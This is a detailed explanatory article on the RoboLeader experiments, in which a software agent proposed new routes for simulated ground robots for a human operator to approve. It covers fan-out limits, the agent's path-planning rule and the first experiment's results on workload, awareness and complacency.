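# The RoboLeader experiments: an intelligent agent that re-plans routes for a team of ground robots under a human supervisor

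## Why one operator needs help to supervise several robots

RoboLeader is a software agent that helps one human operator by planning routes for a team of ground robots. The US Army Research Laboratory built it with the University of Central Florida, starting in 2009, and tested it over the following years in simulated missions. In the early missions, a handful of simulated robots drive through a city along preset routes, each sending back video, and the operator watches the video for armed insurgents and roadside bombs. When something blocks a road, or new intelligence makes a district urgent, a robot needs a new route. RoboLeader draws one on the operator's map, and the operator accepts or changes it. The operators were volunteers from around Orlando, Florida.

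The operator's job is *supervisory control*, which means setting goals for partly autonomous machines, monitoring them and stepping in, instead of steering them. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided this job into five roles, which usually follow one another and then repeat. The supervisor plans what the machine should do, instructs it, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the outcome. Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes, who ran the RoboLeader experiments, set out these roles with Michelle Harper-Sciarini in a 2011 review included in the Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013). They note that how much a supervisor has to monitor and intervene depends on how good the planning and instructions were.

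The military is interested in supervisory control because it could save manpower. Steering a robot by remote control (teleoperation) occupies at least one person's eyes and hands, and in combat that person needs someone else for protection, so one robot takes two soldiers. Supervisory control could allow robots to outnumber soldiers, provided that one person can look after several robots.

### What each added robot costs

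A robot that drives itself still needs a person now and then, to give it the next destination or get it past an obstacle. Olsen and Wood turned this into a formula for *fan-out*, the number of robots that one person can control at once:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot works usefully after an instruction, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to give one. If a robot works for sixty seconds after ten seconds of attention, one person can keep about six robots working. Olsen and Wood tested the formula in four simulated experiments. With 18 robots available for a target search, fan-out for the most autonomous type reached 9 in fairly open surroundings and 5 in cluttered ones, according to the 2011 review in the Army Research Laboratory volume.

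The formula gives an optimistic estimate of how many robots one operator can supervise. It works best if the robots need attention in an orderly sequence and switching between them takes no time or effort, and the other experiments in the same review give little reason to expect either condition. Trouvain and Wolf gave people two, four or eight simulated robots that drove to set locations and waited there for a human inspection. People completed more inspections with four robots than with two, but no more with eight than with four. The average wait for an inspection more than doubled between two robots and four. Participants had difficulty keeping more than two robots active at the same time.

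People also respond more slowly and make more mistakes just after they switch tasks. Psychologists have found this repeatedly, although a cue or a chance to prepare reduces the effect somewhat. In a simulated game with a team of robots, Squire and colleagues measured a delay of several seconds. Operators can also miss what happens on the screen while they are looking elsewhere. Parasuraman and colleagues had people watch video from one drone and one ground robot while icons on a map occasionally changed position. People missed most of these changes, especially when the ground robot stopped and its status bar flashed at the same moment.

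Chadwick had people run one, two or four ground robots, and looked at cases where a robot follows its instructions correctly but the instructions no longer fit the situation, for example when it keeps to a path that has become a poor one. Such an error is harder to notice than a request for help, and the operator has to catch it because the robot can't detect it. The limits of operators' attention showed most clearly in this part of the work. Pilots in a study by Muthard and Wickens showed a similar weakness, noticing only about 30% of the changes that should have led them to revise their flight plans. RoboLeader later took over a similar job for robot operators, noticing when an event has made a route obsolete and finding another one.

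### How many robots is too many

In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009) reviewed studies in which one person used several ground robots to look for targets. They concluded that fan-out levels off "somewhere between 4 and 9+ robots", depending on how autonomous the robots are and how demanding the surroundings are. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010) quote this range in *RoboLeader*, the first technical report on the agent, as part of their case for building it.

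Wang's group's own experiment suggests a slightly higher limit. Participants searched for victims with 4, 8 or 12 robots, setting the robots' waypoints (the points a route passes through) and operating their cameras. They found more victims with 8 robots than with 4 or 12. Workload rose with each increase in team size, and performance per robot fell. Wang and colleagues put the limit for direct human control at 8 to 12 robots. But because the experiment tested only three team sizes, the best number could be anywhere between 4 and 12.

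These figures depend on how much work each machine leaves for the person, so none of them is a fixed limit on human attention. Cummings and Guerlain found that people could manage 16 missiles in flight before performance began to drop, and studies of air traffic controllers found a limit of 17 aircraft. A missile that only needs an occasional change of target takes far less work to supervise than a robot whose video somebody has to search. An agent might help by reducing the work each robot leaves for its supervisor.

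In the Army laboratory's own study, *Human-robot interaction in the context of simulated route reconnaissance missions* (Chen, Durlach and colleagues, 2008), people searched a route for targets with a semiautonomous ground robot, a semiautonomous drone, or a ground robot that they had to drive by remote control. Each person did the mission with each vehicle alone and then with all three together. With all three, they found no more targets than with the drone or the semiautonomous ground robot alone, and they were less likely to finish in the time allowed. They found the fewest targets with the remotely driven robot alone, probably because driving it took so much attention. Slowing the video frame rate or adding a 250-millisecond delay between the operator's command and the robot's response did not significantly change how many targets people found, though both affected how usable they judged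 the system to be.

Barnes, Jentsch and colleagues report in *Five Things You Should Know About Soldier–Robot Teaming* that participants with three vehicles made little use of the several viewpoints and tended to rely on a single vehicle. They chose the drone over the semiautonomous ground robot by three to one, although they found targets equally well with either when it was the only one they had. The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of vehicles alone, because going from one vehicle to three also meant mixing aerial and ground views and adding a robot that needed constant driving. No participant supervised three similar robots that could all operate on their own.

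If one operator can't keep up with several robots, the designer has to choose which part of the work to automate. Wang's group argued in 2009 that, for large teams, automating navigation, particularly path planning, mattered more than automating target recognition. Their follow-up study, *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (2010), supported this argument. Wang, Hsu and colleagues found from both performance and workload that navigation was the limiting factor, and they recommended leaving the search for targets to people. RoboLeader likewise automates route planning and leaves the search to the operator.

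### One agent between the operator and the robots

Chen and colleagues describe RoboLeader as a robotic surrogate for the human operator. The operator makes the high-level decisions, and the agent uses a path-planning algorithm to turn them into detailed commands for less capable robots, which can avoid collisions and drive to a given point but do not plan for the team. The operator then deals with one agent instead of four or eight robots.

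The RoboLeader researchers had some precedent for using an intermediary. At Carnegie Mellon University, Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh had placed a software proxy between human operators and an exploration robot. People who worked through the proxy made more accurate plans, had to re-plan less often, and better understood what the robot could do. But that study involved communication with a single robot, so it doesn't show whether an intermediary also helps with a team.

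Researchers were working on other arrangements at the time. The 2011 review mentions a call-centre model for battlefields with hundreds of unmanned vehicles, in which a robot in difficulty sends a request and an operator deals with it. Operators then don't have to watch robots that are working properly, but the model doesn't help with the kind of error that Chadwick studied, where the robot does not detect that it needs help.

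Another approach was the playbook, on which the Army had its own programme. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, contrast it with plain sequencing, in which the controller gives each robot its task in turn, then adjusts the timing. With a playbook, the controller picks a "play", a coordinated plan that somebody has already encoded, fills in the details and has the whole squad carry it out, much as a football coach would. The controller can also combine the two methods by starting with a play and re-tasking a single robot when circumstances require it. Plays let a person order complicated behaviour in very few steps. But somebody must devise each play beforehand, and Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini warn that deciding what to delegate can itself be a high-workload decision.

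Young and Kott also discuss a design much closer to RoboLeader, in which a "chief robot" receives the mission from a human controller, breaks it into tasks, assigns them to the other robots and sensors, and keeps revising the plan as reports come in. Such a robot can respond to events for which nobody has written a play. It also supplies a solution along with the warning, which seems to matter. Cummings and colleagues tested a display that showed the operator of four drones where the schedule was about to become overloaded, and showing the problem without a solution was no better than showing nothing.

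Chen and colleagues argue that a human is still needed because operators often have goals that nobody has programmed into the robots, and because events on a battlefield may call for a change of plan that the software would not make. The operator therefore makes the final decision on RoboLeader's proposals. But people who work with automation tend to over-rely on it, lose track of the situation and get out of practice at doing the task by hand. An agent that handles the routes for a whole team gives them a lot to over-rely on, and most of the later experiments deal with some form of this problem.

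### Measuring awareness and workload

The experiments needed to count the targets that operators found, which is straightforward, and also to establish whether operators knew what was going on and how hard the work felt to them.

*Situation awareness* (SA) means knowing what is going on. Mica Endsley's definition has three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Chen's team measured SA by interrupting the mission with questions. At set times, for instance three minutes in, the operator's screen went blank except for a question and a box for the answer, so participants had to answer from what they already knew. For one question, they had to mark on an empty map which areas the robots had already searched. For another, they had to identify the robot closest to a particular area of interest. The measure is fairly coarse,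 with five questions in a mission of about half an hour, and neither of these two questions tests projection.

The experiments measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in directly after a task. They rate six items: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the version the laboratory used, people rate each item on a ten-point scale and also choose, from each of the fifteen possible pairs, the item that contributed more to the workload. An item's weight is the number of times the person chose it, from zero to five. The total score is the weighted average of the ratings, which the RoboLeader papers give on a scale that runs to 100. It measures how loaded people felt, which need not match how well they performed.

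### The experiments and where they appeared

There are fewer RoboLeader experiments than publications, so counting papers overstates the evidence. The 2010 technical report, the two-page conference paper *Roboleader* (Chen, Barnes and Qu, 2010) and Experiment 1 of Chen and Barnes's 2012 article in *Human Factors* all describe the same experiment. The report and the article both list 17 men and 13 women, and their average mission times match to within rounding. The article gives the participants' mean age as 24.7, and the report gives it as "24–73 years", evidently a slip for 24.73.

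Experiment 2 of the 2012 article almost certainly appeared a year earlier in *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011). Both papers describe four robots, the same two types of agent error at the same two reliability levels, and the same extra tasks, and their main findings are worded almost identically. An Army report, *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny), seems to describe this experiment as well. *Roboleader For Reconnaissance By A Team Of Robotic Vehicles* (Snyder, Qu and colleagues, 2010) covers the software's architecture.

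The conference paper *Effectiveness Of Roboleader For Dynamic Re-Tasking In An Urban Environment* and a 2012 journal article by Chen and Barnes describe the third experiment, on moving targets. *Human-Agent Teaming For Robot Management In Multitasking Environments* (Chen, Quinn and colleagues, 2013) appears to summarise the fourth, on a convoy. Later experiments kept the convoy and varied how much of its reasoning the agent displayed. The table covers the first four experiments.

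| Experiment | Published | Participants and set-up | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010, 2012 | 30 people; four and eight robots, with or without the agent | Does a reliable agent help, and what does doubling the team cost? |
| Second | 2011, 2012 | 40 people; four robots, agent reliability of 60% or 90% | Which does more harm, false alarms or missed events? |
| Third | 2011, 2012 | A robot team pursuing moving targets; level of assistance varied | Does the agent help to surround a target that moves? |
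| Fourth | 2013 | Three vehicles; manual, semi-automatic or fully automatic route planning | How much of the planning should the agent do while the operator watches for threats? |

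## How RoboLeader planned routes and asked for approval

RoboLeader ran in the Mixed Initiative Experimental (MIX) Testbed, a simulator from the ACTIVE Laboratory at the University of Central Florida. In *The Mixed-Initiative Experimental Testbed For Collaborative Human Robot Interactions*, Barber, Leontyev and colleagues (2008) present it as a tool for training teams of soldiers and robots and for trying out different team compositions. One of its two main programs generates the robots and their surroundings. The other is the *operator control unit* (OCU), the screen on which a person watches the robots and gives them orders. Researchers can rearrange this screen and add side tasks by editing configuration files instead of the program itself, according to the testbed's website, *MIX* (ACTIVE Laboratory, 2011). The same screen can control real robots, though the RoboLeader experiments used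 only simulated ones.

The Army laboratory had already used the testbed with a single robot. *Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability During a Simulated Reconnaisance Mission* (Chen, Drexler and colleagues, 2008) describes a study in which 64 students each took one ground robot through a simulated town. Some also had to watch gauges or answer radio calls. The students had better situation awareness and rated the work as less demanding when the robot followed a planned route by itself than when they steered it with a joystick. RoboLeader's robots also drove themselves, so the remaining navigation work was changing their routes.

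For these missions the screen showed a map with the robots' routes in different colours, and a small video from each robot, framed in the colour of its route. (The researchers tested everyone's colour vision beforehand.) The videos were too small for identifying anybody, so the operator had to click on one to enlarge it. To report an armed insurgent, the operator clicked on the figure in the video, and the map marked the spot automatically. Reporting a bomb took more work, because the operator had to press a button and then find the right place on the map by hand. Operators also used the map to change routes, and they were not searching the videos while they did so.

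### How an event became a new route

In the 2010 technical report, Chen and colleagues divide RoboLeader into an interface, a set of control loops and a path generator. The interface collects data from the simulator. The control loops determine what kind of new route the situation requires and where it should start and end. The path generator finds the streets between those points, and the control loops then assemble the route and send it to the operator's screen.

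The interface stores the data in three kinds of record:

- A vehicle record holds one robot's identification number, its planned route, whether it is disabled, and a tag that links it to an event.
- A waypoint record, stored inside the vehicle record, lists the points on that robot's route and shows which of them it has visited.
- An area record gives the position of a region that matters to the mission, such as a hostile area, a high-priority area or a zone of operation.

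This design requires full knowledge of every detected event and the current state of every robot. A simulator can supply this because it generates both the events and the robots. On a real street, a person or system has to recognise that a road is blocked, and a robot may lose radio contact when its position is needed. The first experiment therefore tested an agent with perfect data. When the researchers later wanted an unreliable agent, they wrote the errors into the scenario.

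Each of the three control loops handles one kind of event. The loops read the tags in the vehicle records and take no action on a robot that has no tag.

The loop for blocked and hostile areas checks which robots' planned routes pass through the area. For each of these routes, it picks reachable start and end points outside the area and calls the path generator once to connect them. The new segment runs tightly around the area and replaces only the blocked stretch of the old route. Chen and colleagues stress this tight fit because the robots are on a reconnaissance mission, and the planned streets are the ones somebody wanted to search.

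The high-priority loop handles intelligence that makes a district urgent. It first selects the robots to divert, but Chen and colleagues do not give the rule for this choice. For each robot, it then calls the generator for a path from the robot's current position to an entrance to the district, and attaches this path to the part of the route that the robot has already driven. Next, it picks an exit from the district and calls the generator again for a path from there to the robot's original destination.

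This second path leads to the destination, not back to the old route. If the software worked as described, any streets that the robot had not yet searched dropped out of its plan unless the new path included them. A diversion to an urgent district could therefore leave much more of the planned search undone than a detour around a roadblock. RoboLeader could partly remedy this when a robot finished early, by proposing to send it to unsearched areas if this would shorten the whole mission. None of the three loops in the report covers this function, so the report's account of the software's parts must be incomplete.

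The loop for disabled vehicles plans a route for recovery forces. It calls the generator once to plan a route from the place where the robot broke down to the robot's original destination, then attaches the result to the stretch the robot had already driven. Chen and colleagues give obstacles, hostile areas and incoming intelligence as examples of events in the first experiment. They don't mention a disabled robot, so this loop may have had no part in the results.

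Programmers could add a capability by writing another loop and having new data in the interface trigger it. Snyder and colleagues, who described the architecture for engineers, emphasise that the team could do this with little change to RoboLeader's existing parts. Within a year, the team had added plans for surrounding a moving target.

### How the path generator chose streets

The path generator works through the street grid one intersection at a time. It begins by calculating the straight line from the start to the end point, which Chen and colleagues call the main resultant. This line stays fixed and is supposed to guide the later decisions, but they do not explain how. The rest of the procedure is clear enough:

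1. Find every intersection that connects directly to the current one.
2. Measure the straight-line distance from each of these neighbours to the end point.
3. Move to the neighbour with the shortest distance.
4. Repeat until the path reaches the end point.

If no street leads straight into the destination, the generator can work its way around it until it finds an entrance.

Chen and colleagues write that the generator is based on A* (pronounced "A-star"), a standard method for finding the shortest or cheapest path through a network. It goes back to 1968 and Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. A* gives each intersection *n* a score:

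f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the distance from the start to *n* along the best path found so far, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. A* keeps a list of the intersections it has reached but not yet continued from, and always continues from the one with the lowest score, even if it passed over that intersection several steps earlier. If h never overestimates the remaining distance, A* always finds a shortest path. The straight-line distance to the goal meets this condition because no route through the streets can be shorter.

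The rule in the 2010 report uses only h, not the distance already covered, and compares only the neighbours of the current intersection. Computer scientists call this kind of search *greedy* because it takes whichever step looks best at the moment. In a 2011 report on the moving-target version, Chen and colleagues again write that the algorithm is based on A*, but they also call it a one-step search routine, which fits the greedy reading. A* itself grew out of a similar idea. While working on path planning for Shakey, an early mobile robot, Nilsson first proposed using only the estimated distance to the goal, and Raphael then suggested adding the distance already covered.

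The published rule does not guarantee a shortest route, though RoboLeader's code may have included a running distance that both reports leave out.

### A detour around a hostile area

On an open grid with blocks of equal length, the greedy rule finds a shortest route, because each move that brings the robot closer to the goal in a straight line also brings it one block closer by road. The rule can fail when something is in the way.

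Suppose that a district has five streets running north to south, A to E, and six running east to west, 1 to 6. A robot at A5 has a planned route through B5, C5, C4, C3 and D3 to E3, a drive of six blocks. Then a report arrives that the four intersections from C2 to C5 are hostile. In this map, R is the robot, X is a hostile intersection and G is the robot's destination:

```
6   .   .   .   .   .
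5   R   .   X   .   .
4   .   .   X   .   .
3   .   .   X   .   G
2   .   .   X   .   .
1   .   .   .   .   .
    A   B   C   D   E
```

The control loop detects that the planned route passes through the hostile area. It could set the start point at B5, the last safe intersection before the area, and the end point at D3, the first safe one after it. The path generator then has to connect B5 with D3.

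From B5, the greedy rule compares three neighbours. B4 is 2.24 blocks from D3 in a straight line, while B6 and A5 are both 3.61 blocks away, so the path turns south to B4 and then continues to B3. B3 is only two blocks from D3, but the hostile area lies between them, and any way around it leads further from the goal at first.

The published rule needs an addition here. If the path moves from B3 to B2, the neighbour closest to D3 is B3 again, so a generator with no memory would go back and forth for ever. Chen and colleagues do not mention a ban on returning to an intersection, but a generator that can work its way around a destination must have had something similar. With such a ban, the path continues south to B1, passes below the hostile area and comes back up on the other side. The table compares this path with the one that A* finds, with distances in blocks.

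| Blocks driven since B5 (g) | Greedy path | h | g + h | A* path | h | g + h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B5 | 2.83 | 2.83 | B5 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 1 | B4 | 2.24 | 3.24 | B6 | 3.61 | 4.61 |
| 2 | B3 | 2.00 | 4.00 | C6 | 3.16 | 5.16 |
| 3 | B2 | 2.24 | 5.24 | D6 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 4 | B1 | 2.83 | 6.83 | D5 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | C1 | 2.24 | 7.24 | D4 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 6 | D1 | 2.00 | 8.00 | D3 | 0.00 | 6.00 |
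| 7 | D2 | 1.00 | 8.00 | | | |
| 8 | D3 | 0.00 | 8.00 | | | |

A* also tries the south first, because B4 and B3 have the lowest scores at that stage. But its score includes the blocks already driven, and the total on the southern side rises to 6.83 at B1. The northern path reaches D3 with a total of 6, so A* never continues from B1. The greedy rule doesn't count the blocks already driven, and it discarded B6 at the first step.

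The control loop would then add the stretch from A5 to B5 before the new segment and the stretch from D3 to E3 after it. The full route is ten blocks long with the greedy segment and eight with the A* segment.

Two extra blocks may not matter much, and the longer route could even be better. The researchers told participants to finish searching the area in as little time as possible, so a good route had to balance speed against the ground it covered. If no robot had yet been through the southern streets, the detour past B1 might save another robot the trip. Neither g nor h measures how much unsearched ground a route covers. An operator reviewing the proposal could improve on it by spotting a shorter way around or by knowing which streets still needed searching.

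### Accepting or changing a proposal

When a robot met an unexpected obstacle, its video picture flashed, and when intelligence came in from elsewhere, the operator heard an alert and saw an icon appear on the map. Operators working without RoboLeader received the same alerts but had to find the affected robot and plan a new route themselves. Those with RoboLeader could accept its proposed route by clicking a button, or change it by dragging its waypoints.

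In the example, an operator who preferred the northern detour could have dragged the waypoints up to street 6. That required comparing the two detours and then making several mouse movements, while accepting the proposal took one click. Operators had several videos to search and were told to finish quickly, so they had good reason to accept and return to the videos, especially if the earlier proposals had been sound.

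*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) presents a ten-level scale that designers often use to describe such arrangements. At level 1 the computer gives no help. From level 2 to level 4 it offers options, narrowing from a complete set to a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for the human, and the levels differ in how much it tells the human afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

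RoboLeader's route proposals belong at level 5. The agent suggests one route, and the robot follows it once the operator clicks to approve it. If the operator doesn't respond, the robot keeps its old plan, whereas at level 6 it would switch to the new one. This difference matters most when the operator is busy. Level 5 prevents a robot from following a bad new route that nobody has looked at, but if the operator is slow to respond, the robot may wait at a roadblock or head towards a hostile area.

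Parasuraman and his co-authors also distinguish four functions that a designer can automate separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Level 5 describes how RoboLeader chose a route. RoboLeader was more independent in the first two functions, because it gathered information about events and worked out which robots they affected without needing permission. After the operator accepted a route, the robot drove it without further help. The search for insurgents and bombs was the most demanding visual work, but it remained at level 1, with no automation, because the robots had no software for recognising targets. Rating the whole system at a single level would hide this difference.

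Chen and colleagues also state that RoboLeader could check the operator's own plans by simulating their outcomes. But in their account of the experiment, they describe only proposals from RoboLeader to the operator, and they do not explain how the screen would have displayed a simulation's results.

### What the operator could see of a proposal

When a proposal arrived, the operator could see the new route on the map and open the video from any of the robots. The map also marked some of the events. In the second experiment, a red square marked a hostile area and a blue square marked a high-priority one. An operator who saw a new route bending around a red square could easily work out why the robot needed it.

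It was much harder to work out why RoboLeader had chosen this route. The descriptions of the screen do not mention any display of the alternatives, the length of the new route compared with the old one, or the streets that the robot would no longer search. In the example above, the operator would have seen a ten-block route passing south of a red square, and would have had to trace the streets by eye to discover that an eight-block route existed to the north.

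The display left out even more when RoboLeader diverted a robot to a high-priority area. The operator saw which robot the agent had picked, but not why. It might have been the closest robot, or the one with the least left to search. These criteria could favor different robots, so an operator who didn't know which criterion applied couldn't easily tell whether the agent had overlooked something.

The questions that interrupted the missions also did not test whether operators understood why RoboLeader had preferred one detour to another. Chen and colleagues list nine of these questions in an appendix to the 2010 report. One asked for the name of the route that the operator had edited last, another asked which route had changed to avoid a hostile area, and a third asked which route had changed to take in a high-priority area. An operator could answer all three correctly just by keeping track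 of the changes.

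## The first experiment: four or eight robots with a reliable agent

RoboLeader was based on the idea that one person could supervise more robots if an agent re-planned their routes. The first experiment tested this with teams of four and eight robots and an agent that made no mistakes. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 30 participants, paid $15 an hour, to work with or without RoboLeader. Each person did one mission with four robots and one with eight, in varied order so that practice would not favour either team size.

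This 2 × 2 mixed design tests team size much better than it tests the agent. Each person completed a mission with each team size, so differences in people's search skills matter little when comparing the two sizes. Testing the agent, however, meant comparing two different groups of people. The published averages are consistent with groups of 15, which are small enough that a few unusually good searchers can hide an effect or create a false one. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for participants' scores on spatial ability and attentional control.

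Participants first spent about an hour on self-paced training and had to show that they remembered every step without help. Each mission lasted roughly half an hour and contained ten armed insurgents and ten roadside bombs, as well as friendly soldiers and civilians who made the search harder. The robots also ran into three obstacles and participants received three intelligence messages per mission, each of which called for a new route. The researchers told participants to do their best at both searching and re-routing.

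### What doubling the team cost

| Average per mission | 4 robots, no agent | 8 robots, no agent | 4 robots, RoboLeader | 8 robots, RoboLeader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgents found (of 10) | 6.7 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Bombs found (of 10) | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| All targets found | 75.0% | 61.3% | 77.0% | 62.7% |
| SA questions answered correctly | 46.3% | 26.7% | 48.7% | 23.8% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 67.4 | 71.4 | 61.3 | 67.1 |

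Without the agent, the share of targets people found was 13.7 percentage points lower with eight robots than with four, a drop of nearly three of the 20 targets. With the agent, the drop was 14.3 points. RoboLeader did not reduce the drop, which is disappointing for an agent meant to make larger teams manageable. The effect of team size itself is hard to doubt, since it was highly significant for insurgents and bombs separately. In the 2012 journal article's combined analysis, team size accounted for about half of the variation not explained by the other factors.

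Situation awareness fell even more steeply. The share of correct answers dropped by about two fifths without the agent and by half with it. Even with four robots, people got fewer than half of the questions right.

Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in awareness between the two groups, and conclude that RoboLeader did not put its users "out of the loop", a term for losing awareness of a job after automation takes it over, as people often do. I think the evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because it comes from five questions per mission in two groups of 15 people. In the eight-robot missions, the RoboLeader group scored slightly lower, and scores varied so much that the data are also consistent with a real loss of one question in five.

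The workload scores show how much the design matters. Going from four robots to eight raised the average rating from 64.3 to 69.3. Having RoboLeader lowered it from 69.4 to 64.1, which is a slightly bigger difference. Only the effect of team size reached statistical significance, most likely because each person had rated both team sizes but had worked either with the agent or without it. So the experiment leaves open whether RoboLeader made the work feel easier. (Spatial ability, attentional control, gaming and gender also affected some of the results.)

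The four-robot and eight-robot missions both contained the same 20 targets, so operators with eight robots had twice as many videos to watch but no more targets to find. An operator who divided the time evenly could keep each video enlarged for a quarter of the four-robot mission, but only an eighth of the eight-robot mission. The number of targets people found fell by less than a fifth, so they coped fairly well given that they had half as much time for each video.

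Chen and colleagues describe the result as less efficiency with more resources, which is right for a fixed number of targets. But an army would normally send more robots to search more ground, where there might be more to find. Someone who finds 61% of the targets in a large district can still find more targets in total than someone who finds 75% in a small one. The experiment doesn't show at what point the extra ground stops making up for the extra misses, or whether performance began to slip at five robots or held up until seven.

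### Where the three minutes came from

RoboLeader did make the missions shorter. They took 20.68 minutes on average with the agent and 23.77 without it:

(23.77 − 20.68) ÷ 23.77 = 0.13

This is a statistically significant saving of 13%, or about three minutes. The technical report treats it as the expected benefit of help with route planning. But the journal article adds that these times exclude the time people spent modifying the plans, so the saving did not come from sparing people the work of drawing routes. RoboLeader's advantage would presumably have been larger if that time had been included.

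The article infers that the agent's routes were more efficient than the ones people drew. This may well be true, even though the rule in the technical report does not guarantee the shortest path. But the three-minute saving has at least two other possible explanations.

One is that RoboLeader responded faster. People without it had to find the affected robot before they could start rerouting it, and a robot stuck behind an obstacle may have stood still in the meantime. Neither account makes clear whether the excluded time includes this delay or only the time spent editing the route.

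The other is that RoboLeader sent robots that finished early to unsearched areas, which could shorten the whole mission even if every detour was mediocre. People without the agent would have had to think of this themselves while searching several videos. Chen and colleagues did not test the detours and the redeployments separately, so the 13% reflects their combined effect and does not show how well the path generator chose streets.

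### Why a faster mission did not mean more targets

The perfect planner had no visible effect on the search, even though someone who doesn't have to plan routes should have more attention left for the videos.

Part of the reason is that there was little planning for RoboLeader to take over. A mission of 20-odd minutes had six events, or about one every four minutes, and between events the robots in both groups followed their routes by themselves. People had to search throughout the mission. This also helps to explain the contrast with the experiments by Wang's group, where people set the waypoints by hand and navigation was the bottleneck. In the RoboLeader experiment, the robots had preset routes even in the group without the agent, so most of the navigation was already automatic.

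A later experiment is consistent with this. Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023) had 39 people monitor remote mobile robots while other tasks occasionally interrupted them. Some interruptions were robot faults they had to correct, and others were messages unrelated to the robots. The interruptions made the work feel harder but did not significantly change performance, whereas the number of robots affected it greatly. RoboLeader removed one kind of interruption but did not change the number of videos. From these findings, one would expect it to ease the workload a little and leave search performance about the same, and the averages in the table roughly match.

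RoboLeader may have freed some attention, but it also shortened the missions, so people had less time to search for targets. The group with the agent found 14.0 targets per mission in 20.7 minutes, while the other group found 13.6 in 23.8 minutes, a difference of about 18% in targets per minute. If the researchers had asked people to search as thoroughly as possible in a fixed time, rather than as fast as possible, the benefit might have been more targets found instead of shorter missions.

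The experiment makes a large benefit unlikely, but a modest one could have gone undetected. With four robots, the RoboLeader group found 2 percentage points more of the targets. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations without the adjustment for ability, runs from about 8 points worse to 12 points better. The true effect could therefore range from a loss of one or two targets to a gain of two.

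### Fewer clicks on the videos

The researchers counted how often people clicked on a robot's video to enlarge it, but only one of the two full accounts, the technical report, includes the result. People with RoboLeader clicked significantly less often than people without it. Both groups clicked more when there were eight robots, but the increase was smaller in the RoboLeader group. Chen and colleagues call this "significant complacency behavior" and write that such a striking difference needs further investigation.

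The journal article, published two years later, omits the difference between the groups without giving a reason. The only result it reports about the clicks is that people with higher spatial ability made more of them. The abstract of Chen and colleagues' short conference paper mentions neither the clicks nor the time saved. Someone who read only the journal article would not know that the agent had changed how people searched.

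The omission is a pity, because the finding is interesting. But I don't think "complacency" is the right word for it. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. RoboLeader made no errors in this experiment, so nobody could have monitored it too little. Besides, someone who wanted to check a proposed route would look at the map rather than the videos. The videos were for finding insurgents and bombs, which RoboLeader did not do.

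There are also other possible explanations for the difference in clicks. The RoboLeader group's missions were 13% shorter, so the group would have clicked less even at the same rate, and the report compares total clicks, not clicks per minute. Some of the other group's clicks may also have had nothing to do with searching. When a robot was blocked, its video flashed, and people who had to plan the detour themselves had good reason to enlarge the video and look. People with RoboLeader had less reason to, because the detour was already on the map.

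The RoboLeader group clicked less but found as many targets as the other group, and the number of clicks did not significantly predict the number of targets found. With 30 people, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate link. The number of clicks also may not reflect how well a person searched, since someone can search well with a few long looks or badly with many short ones. The researchers did not record eye movements, which could have told these apart.

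Something like complacency may still have played a part. Perhaps having a competent assistant for the routes made people relax about the whole mission, including the part they still had to do themselves. That would be a problem if it carried over to missions with fewer or better-hidden targets. But showing it would require evidence that people missed something they would otherwise have caught, and there is none in the first experiment. People with a reliable planner opened the videos less often and found about as much as people without one.

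### How many robots one person supervises now

Researchers still don't agree on how many machines one person can supervise. In recent studies, the number is mostly below ten when the person has to watch each machine closely, which is close to the four or eight robots in the first RoboLeader experiment. It is much higher in systems where the machines need a person only occasionally.

The closest recent comparison is *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), in which 24 people monitored three to nine simulated automated vehicles in a suburb modelled on Coventry, in England. They only had to notice when a vehicle might need help, and a separate operator then dealt with it. Monitoring was best with five to seven vehicles, situation awareness peaked at five, and people could handle a temporary increase to nine. With only three vehicles, they tended to micro-manage and often called for unnecessary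 interventions. RoboLeader's operators also had to edit routes and find bombs, so their limit may well be lower.

Few researchers have looked for the limit directly. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2024), in *How Many Robots Is Too Many?*, reviewed 35 non-military studies of one person with several robots and found plateaus reported at about six robots in one case and nine in others. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, doubt that a universal number exists, because the limit depends on the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour. In their experiments, 34 people watched short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and tried to spot which colour of drone had disappeared. Accuracy fell when the number of drones jumped by eight or more from one clip to the next, so the size of the previous team can matter as well as the current one.

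*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* describes a 2025 experiment with an agent that recommends actions to a person in charge of several drones. People covered more of the search area with the agent's help. They also believed that they could manage 7.5 drones with it and 6.8 without it, but this small gain in confidence doesn't show that they could manage more drones. RoboLeader was also useful, but going from four robots to eight reduced the number of targets people found by as much with RoboLeader as without it.

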